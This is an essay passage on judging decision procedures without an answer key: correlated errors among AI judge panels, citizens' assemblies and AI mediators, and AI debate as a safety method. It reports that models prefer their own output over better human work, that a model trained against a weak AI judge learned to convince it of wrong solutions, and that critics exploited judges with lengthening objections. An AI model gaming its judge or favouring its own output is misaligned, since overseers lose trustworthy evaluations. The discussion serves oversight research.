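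Statisticians have used more general versions for decades. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates on medical records when the true answers are unavailable. Their data were five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The method starts with a guess about each patient, based for example on the majority opinion. It estimates each anaesthetist's error rates as if those guesses were right, then revises the guesses by giving more weight to the anaesthetists who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

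The number of judges needed doesn't change if they make different kinds of error. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count seven unknowns for three doctors diagnosing a disease. These are each doctor's rate of false alarms, each doctor's rate of missed cases, and the proportion of patients with the disease. Three yes-or-no diagnoses can come out in eight patterns. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 100 per cent, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

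Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, need only two tests to estimate error rates because they use two populations in which the disease is not equally common. They assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri. From the test results alone, they estimate that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the Tine 3.1 per cent.

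Their equations also have a mirror solution, in which the sick people are healthy and the healthy people are sick. They rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance, which nobody is likely to dispute. They could also check part of the result against laboratory cultures, which had shown that 362 patients in the sanatorium study had tuberculosis. Among these patients, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0 per cent and the Tine test 3.3 per cent.

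The agreement is impressive, but it covers only missed cases. Hui and Walter say that assuming independence should be reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But they apply the method to two skin tests, which would probably fail on some of the same people.

### How a shared error looks like accuracy

A *shared error* is a mistake that several judges tend to make together. Suppose three judges share a false belief that leads them all to the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions. On the rest, each is right 87.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each judge's overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 87.5, or 70 per cent. Any two judges agree on all the questions affected by the false belief and on about 78 per cent of the rest, or 82.5 per cent overall. From this agreement rate, the three-judge method estimates each judge's accuracy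 at about 90 per cent.

A different pattern can make the best judge look like the worst. Suppose judges 1 and 2 always give the same answer and are right 70 per cent of the time, while judge 3 works independently and is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Situation | True accuracy of judges 1, 2 and 3 | Agreement of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 | Accuracy according to the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 80, 70, 75 | 62, 65, 60 | 80, 70, 75 |
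| All three share a false belief | 70, 70, 70 | 82.5, 82.5, 82.5 | 90, 90, 90 |
| Judges 1 and 2 always answer alike | 70, 70, 80 | 100, 62, 62 | 100, 100, 62 |

Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The estimates suggested that the second radiologist missed 36 per cent of cases, against 24 and 25 per cent for the other two, and also raised more false alarms. That radiologist may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the results also fit the possibility that the first and third radiologists made the same mistakes. They think shared errors are likely whenever doctors have had similar training.

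A fourth judge makes it possible to test for this, because there are then more facts than unknowns, but the test can be weak. If a fourth judge had the same false belief as the three in the table's second row, all four would agree on 66.9 per cent of the questions. Four independent judges with 90.3 per cent accuracy, the method's estimate before rounding, would all agree on 66.5 per cent. Even splits would occur on 5.7 per cent of the questions with the shared belief and 4.6 per cent with independent judges. Detecting that difference reliably would take a few thousand questions, even though the judges' real accuracy is 20 points lower than it seems. Regnault's comparisons of thermometers had the same limit.

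### Panels of AI judges

Developers now often use language models to grade other language models' output, and many use panels of models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Researchers can test whether this happens on questions that have an answer key.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether, in each of 1,000 pairs, one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent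 expected under the jury theorem.

Kohli summarises this with an "effective" number of judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the judges provide about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with that correlation can never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The answer key in this study was the majority opinion of 100 people on each item, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

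The problem persists with better models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers. Each was 91 to 93 per cent accurate on a benchmark of paired responses, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges who each erred on 8 per cent of items would both be wrong on about 0.6 per cent. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5 per cent, so when one of these models is wrong, another usually is too.

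Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same developer and leading models from different ones. Mixing strong and weak models did help, as adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of the three leading models alone was right 93.3 per cent of the time, against 91.5 per cent for the mixed panel, so the added independence did not make up for the smaller models' lower accuracy.

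Judges of different types can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader, and found that the two kinds erred in the same places and agreed with each other more than with the human graders. The results don't show why. Both kinds may have applied the grading instructions too literally, for example, or the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions.

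An error that favours AI systems over people would be a particular problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff could see this because they graded the work themselves. If several models shared this preference, a panel of them might unanimously choose the worse report, and anyone who had only the votes would take the unanimity as good evidence that the panel was right.

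More sophisticated ways of counting the votes can't do much about this. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and a scheme that gave more accurate models more weight. They closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which errors the judges share, then choosing the voting rule accordingly. This is sensible, but it needs a much better answer key than the eleven questions that would settle the three-judge case. A few easy questions can show that a judge does better than chance, but finding a shared error requires examples of the kind of question that the judges get wrong together.

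### Asking people to predict the vote

Sometimes a minority knows that the majority is making a mistake. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a way to find such minorities. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more common than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

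One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 65 per cent say yes. They mostly expect others to agree. People who know the right answer also expect many to say yes, because they can see why the mistake is tempting. If the average prediction is that 76 per cent will say yes and 24 per cent will say no, then "no" is surprisingly popular, because 35 per cent chose it.

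The method relies on the strong assumption that people share an accurate idea of how the vote would go if each answer were true, though they don't need to know which answer is true. Suppose everybody knows that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65 per cent would if it weren't. Nobody is sure which is true, so each person predicts something between 65 and 90. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual figure is 65, below the average prediction, and the method correctly chooses "no". If it were the capital, the figure would be 90, above the average prediction, and the method would choose "yes".

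Without that, the method can favour a minority's answer just because other people underestimate how common it is. Suppose 8 per cent of a town wrongly believe that the water is poisoned. Their neighbours rarely meet them and guess that 3 per cent think so, while the believers themselves guess 20 per cent. The average prediction is a little over 4 per cent, which is below the actual 8 per cent, so the false belief is surprisingly popular. The method also can't help when everybody makes the same mistake, because there is no informed minority.

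The assumption is especially hard to justify for political questions. More people would say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital, because they would have learned it at school. It is much harder to tell whether more people would call a tax unjust if it really were unjust, or how many more.

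## Citizens' assemblies and AI mediators

A citizens' assembly tries to improve people's opinions before collecting them, whereas statistical methods for judging voters take opinions as they are. The organisers choose a small group of ordinary people at random, give them balanced information and time to talk, and then ask what they think. Political scientists call these groups *minipublics*. Researchers can question the members before and after, watch the discussion, and repeat it with other people, so they know much more about how a minipublic reached its conclusions than about how a national electorate did. It is less clear how much this helps them judge whether the conclusions are correct.

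### A weekend in Dallas

Minipublics differ in size and in whether and how they make a collective decision. A citizens' jury has up to about two dozen members, who try to agree on recommendations. A citizens' assembly is larger (British Columbia's had about 160 members), meets over several weekends, and usually ends by voting on its recommendations. A *deliberative poll*, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, often has several hundred participants and makes no collective decision. Each participant fills in a confidential questionnaire before the event and again at the end.

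A well-documented example is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues studied in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas. The research organisation NORC had recruited them by stratified random sampling, drawing people at random from different parts of the population so that the sample resembled the whole. NORC also recruited a control group of 844 people, who stayed at home and answered essentially the same questions at about the same times.

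The participants received a briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and agreed on questions to put to panels of competing experts. They then rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Republicans and Democrats had been sharply divided on 26 of the proposals at the start. The table shows the average ratings for five of these.

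| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.30, 2.39 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64, 6.11 | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 4.52, 6.38 | 7.28, 8.17 | 2.76, 1.79 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 3.25, 3.15 | 6.90, 6.09 | 3.66, 2.94 |
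| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.50, 2.96 | 8.10, 7.94 | 4.59, 4.98 |

The parties moved closer together on most of these proposals. On the Green New Deal the gap grew slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### Knowledge and changes of mind

Researchers often quiz participants on facts before and after a deliberative poll, and Fishkin and colleagues report that participants in a Dallas poll gained knowledge. Scoring the quiz requires an answer key, but not a controversial one, since people who disagree about immigration can still agree on how many immigrants arrived last year. A higher score shows that participants learned something, but inferring that they also decided better requires assuming that political judgements tend to improve as people become better informed.

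That seems plausible in general, but it depends on which facts they learn. If a briefing on the minimum wage contained ten true facts about lost jobs and none about higher pay, its readers would do better on a quiz but might well make a worse judgement about the policy. Organisers try to prevent this by having people from both sides check the briefing, since opponents can often agree that a document is fair to both sides even when they can't agree on the policy.

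Measuring opinion change requires no answer key. The control group's views hardly moved, so the event itself probably caused the changes. Reading the briefing alone would not have been enough, because in earlier deliberative polls people who received only information showed little or no change. But a change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement. On four of the five polarised immigration proposals, Republicans moved towards the Democrats, while Democrats moved further in the direction they already leaned. A supporter of immigration could credit good information and an opponent could suspect a slanted briefing, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

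The parties also ended up closer together, which may make it easier to pass laws. But this doesn't show that their views became more accurate, because there is no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between two parties. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, participants eventually went back to their old views. One-sided news may have undone a real improvement, or participants may only have been accommodating the people around them.

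### Orderly preferences and consistent reasons

A *coherence test* checks whether a procedure's outputs fit together, without using an answer key. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean applied one to deliberative polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They were interested in a problem that can arise when a group votes on three or more options. Suppose that three equally large groups of residents rank low, medium and high spending on a park:

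- low, then medium, then high
- medium, then high, then low
- high, then low, then medium

Two thirds prefer low to medium, two thirds prefer medium to high, and two thirds prefer high to low, so whatever the council chooses, a majority would rather have something else. This cycle depends on the residents in the last group, who prefer either extreme to the middle. There would be no cycle if preferences were *single-peaked*, meaning that everyone placed the options on the same line and liked them less the further they were from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite would then beat every alternative.

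Real groups rarely fit this pattern perfectly, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit the same line, which is two thirds in the park example. They found that this share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated most effectively. Agreement about what to do did not generally increase, so participants may have been getting clearer about what they disagreed on. A majority decision is more stable when more rankings fit the same line, but people who all see a choice as one between cheap and expensive can still choose the wrong amount. A briefing that covered only cost would probably make most of their rankings fit the same line.

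In *How Deliberation Happens* (2024), the political scientist Simon Niemeyer and colleagues use a *deliberative reason index* to test the connection between people's reasons and their conclusions. Participants rate how far they agree with a set of considerations, then rank the policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between the two people's ratings and the correlation between their rankings. If the correlation is 0.8 for ratings but −0.6 for rankings, the two people accept much the same reasons but draw nearly opposite conclusions, which suggests that at least one of them has not thought it through. If both correlations are 0.8, or both are −0.6, the pair is consistent. The index is higher when the differences between the two correlations are smaller.

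Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the vast majority. It rose most where organisers had first helped participants work as a group. But people can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, as when two people both mistakenly believe that a dam is about to burst and both want to demolish it. A low score is therefore better evidence of bad reasoning than a high score is of a right answer.

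### Separate panels and like-minded groups

Organisers could also give the same question to several panels. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public would support a policy after careful discussion. Support in two random panels of 150 people should then differ by no more than about 11 percentage points 19 times out of 20. If it differed by 30 points, something other than the public's considered judgement must be affecting the results, such as a persuasive moderator. Organisers can run this test without knowing the correct answer, but panels that use the same misleading briefing may all make the same mistake.

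In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie report an experiment with panels that were not random. They assigned 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, to small groups with others from their own city. The groups discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples, and a treaty on global warming. On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike, even when people stated them anonymously.

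The discussions increased agreement within each city, which would have looked like success to anyone who measured only that, but they also moved the two cities apart on the same questions. Regnault's two mercury thermometers had failed in the same way. If the treaty was a good idea, Colorado Springs moved away from the right answer, and if it was a bad idea, Boulder did. If the right answer lay somewhere between them, both did. So on each issue, people in at least one city came to agree more while becoming less accurate, and we can know this without knowing which city it was.

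Sunstein gives two explanations for this effect. Members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they also adjust their views to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues designed the Dallas event to counter both. The random groups and the briefing supplied opposing arguments, and nobody had to reveal a final opinion to the group. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them.

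These precautions work best when the public itself is divided. If nine people in ten share a prejudice, there is about a 25 per cent chance that everyone in a random group of 13 will share it. Including a minority opinion in the briefing might help, but only if the organisers know there is a prejudice to correct.

### What Hannon takes from assemblies

Hannon also uses this research to defend epistemic democracy. Researchers can test what participants know, ask them to state the arguments on both sides, and map the structure of those arguments. He accepts that convergence alone does not show that a group has succeeded, and that a moderated meeting is very different from national politics, with its entrenched interests and media. But he replies that countries could give minipublics a permanent role, for example by filling one chamber of a legislature by lottery. He also thinks the research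 proves that one can measure a procedure's merits without a controversial list of correct outcomes, even if we can learn little from it about existing democracies.

Researchers, though, have mostly measured whether the conditions for good decisions are present. Estlund built similar conditions into his model deliberation, and researchers can check some of them in real assemblies. These measurements don't prove that meeting the conditions leads to the right answer.

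Researchers could give assemblies questions that events will later settle, such as whether a new programme will reduce reoffending within two years. They could then check whether the assemblies that gained most in knowledge or consistency also made the best predictions. If not, those gains would be poor evidence of an assembly's reliability on questions that events never settle.

### How the Habermas Machine works

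Assemblies are slow and expensive, and confident speakers can dominate them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that takes over part of the mediator's job. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

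About five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and usually some reasons. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system treats the predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the participants also rank, without ever talking to one another during the process.

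To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a large bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show how the machine compares with professionals.

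A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The article's summary also mentions higher ratings for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, however, the raters saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's views, though they thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

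Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the majority's lead over the minority on an issue, in percentage points. The lead grew by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change.

The machine achieved this without ignoring minorities. On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group. In a text analysis, minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The researchers could check how well the statements represented participants because they knew what every participant had written. They could also compare the machine's predicted rankings with the real ones. It is therefore much easier to judge whether a mediator represents people accurately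 than whether those people are right.

None of these results measures correctness. The developers trained the system to produce statements that people would endorse, rather than training it for correctness. If all five members of a group believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, the statement they liked best would probably contain that error. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to ill-informed statements.

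### Nine questions and one machine

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, without expert testimony. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the assembly also tested whether separate groups move in the same direction. They did on five of the questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
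| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Opinions about Brexit did not move at all.

People in different groups may have found the same reasons convincing, or the machine may have influenced them all in the same direction. To test the second possibility, Tessler and colleagues looked at whether groups that received more statements leaning towards a position were more likely to move towards it, and found no significant relationship. This is some evidence against bias, but all the groups had the same mediator. If it always expressed one side's case a little more persuasively, comparing the groups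 might not reveal this shared error.

A test more like Regnault's would vary the mediator. Some panels could use this system, others a system built on a different company's model, and others a trained person. If the panels all moved the same way on prisons, the mediator would probably not be the cause, though the panels could still all be mistaken.

### Larger groups and absent participants

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, considers how to include many more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the statements from the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at each level. The researchers warn that in large groups a system trained to win endorsement might produce bland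 statements, and that it is already hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody expressed.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that a faster mediator does not overcome the limits of human attention, since participants still have to read, write and return to the discussion. Using representatives raises a new question of whether each one argues as its owner would. Asking the owner can partly check this, but an owner who had not followed the discussion might not know what she would have said.

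*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Assemblies rely on random selection to make their panels representative, but if sceptics decline their invitations, a panel may be unrepresentative on any question where their views differ from other people's.

Those who do take part may not notice much difference. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money between charities. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and their average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 with one and 4.5 without.

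*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that designing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas did not hold that discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues had replied to a similar worry in 2024 that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes endorsement even weaker evidence that a statement's position is correct.

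### Groups with a right answer to find

Some experiments measure correctness by using tasks with a known answer. In a *hidden profile* task, each member of a group has different information, and the group can be sure of the right answer only if members share what they know, like Estlund's blind men around the elephant. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and each person could see some ratings that the others could not.

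An AI facilitator that had not seen the ratings followed the discussion. It summarised what people had said, prompted quiet members, and argued against agreements that came too quickly. In some groups it wrote to each member privately, and in others to everyone at once. All three members chose the right candidate in 33 per cent of the groups without a facilitator and in 57 per cent of the groups with either kind.

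This is a large improvement, but a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the facilitator also made unanimity more common. Córdova and colleagues report odds ratios for unanimity, which readers can use to work out how many groups agreed on a wrong answer.

| Result | No facilitator | Private AI facilitator | Shared AI facilitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
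| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were right 65 per cent of the time without a facilitator, and 70 or 68 per cent with one. So most of the gain came from turning divided groups into unanimous ones, and the number that agreed on a wrong candidate also rose. These figures don't show whether majority votes would have improved, since many of the divided groups may have had two members who were right. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed more of their private information about the best candidate, which is some sign of better discussion. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether such a facilitator would help when there is no correct answer.

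An earlier, larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay 2025), 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator led people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. Someone who measured only the quality of the discussion might have concluded that the groups were deciding better. This is also a reason to be cautious about Hannon's evidence, which consists largely of improvements in what people know and how they discuss it.

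### Peter's alternative

In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008), Peter judges deliberation without reference to correct outcomes, so she doesn't need to show that it leads to them. She argues that a democratic decision is legitimate if the process behind it is fair both politically and in how it treats people's contributions to knowledge. For the second kind of fairness, she borrows four conditions from the philosopher of science Helen Longino: there are recognised places for criticism, people respond to the criticism they receive, critics can appeal to public standards, and nobody's opinion counts for more just because that person is rich or powerful.

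An observer can check much of this without knowing the correct answers. The conditions also lead to the right judgment in some of the cases above. Peter could criticise the Colorado groups for hearing too few opposing views, whatever the truth about the climate treaty. She could also explain why a group that keeps disagreeing may be doing well, since she thinks dissent helps people discover problems they had not understood.

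In her 2016 essay, Peter adds that the two sides in a dispute like the one over the minimum wage are accountable to each other as well as to the truth. It is doubtful that the Habermas Machine meets this standard, because it revises its statements in response to criticism but the participants never have to answer one another. A deliberative poll seems better in this respect, even if it produces less agreement.

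The weakness of the 2008 view is that it leaves no independent standard by which a fair decision could be wrong. Suppose an assembly meets all four conditions and recommends closing a hospital, and a year later nearly everyone who took part thinks this was a terrible mistake. Peter can say that a new discussion should reverse the decision, but not that the first discussion failed to find the right answer, which is probably how the participants would describe it. It is also hard to explain why people should respond to criticism, except by saying that it helps them find their mistakes.

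In 2016 she kept accuracy as the aim of belief and described good deliberation as a "proxy" for good conduct in pursuing it, so her account allows that the assembly was wrong about the hospital. But she also held that deliberation can be valuable even when it makes people's beliefs less accurate. Someone choosing between two equally fair ways of running an assembly would still want to know which was more likely to keep a needed hospital open, and her account gives no way to find out.

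## AI debates judged by people who cannot see the answer

Another way to use AI in deliberation is to have two systems argue with each other and let a person decide which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Developers often train a system by rewarding the answers that people judge to be good, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. When the questions get too hard for that, a second copy of the system would help the judges by arguing against the first.

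### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

Two AI systems are given the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until a judge picks a winner, in a zero-sum game. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can assess these points even though they hadn't thought of them.

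The argument that debate's structure rewards honesty depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who gives a false answer can expect the opponent to expose it and win, so both debaters do best by being honest. In Rawls's cake-cutting example, the cutter similarly has a reason to cut equal slices because he chooses last.

The argument is most precise in mathematics. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong. Bob, her opponent, picks a half she got wrong, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect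 play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle a very large class of problems this way, including who would win a game of Go of limited length.

The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistake at the last step and that Bob can always find the false half. Human judges are less dependable, so Alice could open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and Bob's reply might rely on premises that the judge rejects. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

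### Hiding the answer from the judge

An experiment on AI debate needs debaters who have an advantage over the judge on a question whose answer somebody knows. The 2018 proposal gave them an advantage in knowledge rather than reasoning ability, by letting them see something that the judge couldn't. In the first test, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them.

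Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about written stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or another AI model, never saw the story. After reading three rounds of argument, with quotations that software had checked against the text, the judge chose between the two answers. The researchers compared this with giving the judge no help and with *consultancy*, in which the judge can question a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which was the wrong one half the time.

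| Help for the judge | Human judges right | AI judges right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get about 89 per cent of such questions right, so debate brought the human judges close to that.

In this design, the experimenters can test debate because they have the answer key, which also means they don't need debate to find out what happens in the story. The test is still useful because it shows how well debate works for people without a key, and nobody will have one for questions that people can't answer unaided.

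Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a stand-in for the judge rated highest, which requires no answer key. Judges of debates then became more accurate, while judges with a single adviser became less accurate. So, at least on these stories, training debaters simply to win would have helped the judges find the truth.

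Earlier debates of one or two turns on the same collection of stories did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found an improvement with human debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three explanations for the difference: the later debates were longer, the judges couldn't read any of the story, and the judges could ask questions.

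Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding information from a judge doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning. A debater can win over a judge who hasn't read a story by quoting its decisive sentence, but this doesn't show that debate would help a judge who had all the evidence and couldn't follow it.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that harder case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger AI model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. It raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points compared with having no critic, mainly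 because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

In the other two pairings it made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a debater who knows no more than the judge is unlikely to help much. Testing whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising right solutions requires knowing the correct answers.

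*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate for training, its original purpose. A model solved mathematics problems, and its reward depended on whether a weaker AI judge believed the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure its accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions, so its rewards went up while its accuracy went down. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers.

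The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the delay in the decline may matter more, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting each objection to 150 words solved this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add a restriction like this.

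### Judges with opinions of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on public health, a subject on which many people already have views, unlike a story they haven't read. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after they talked to a single adviser. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started out right, about half of them changed their minds.

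Sceptics improved by 7 points with debate and by 5 points with an adviser, a difference that could easily be chance. The answer key came from scientific journal articles. That is a sensible choice, but the debates were supposed to help people who distrust those journals, and such people would not accept the scores as evidence that debate leads to the truth.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges about little-known technologies and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with a single adviser. However, the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a further test, judges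 read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Their accuracy went from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which the article describes as a benefit that transfers, but the change was far from statistically significant. Results for AI judges were mixed. For example, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent.

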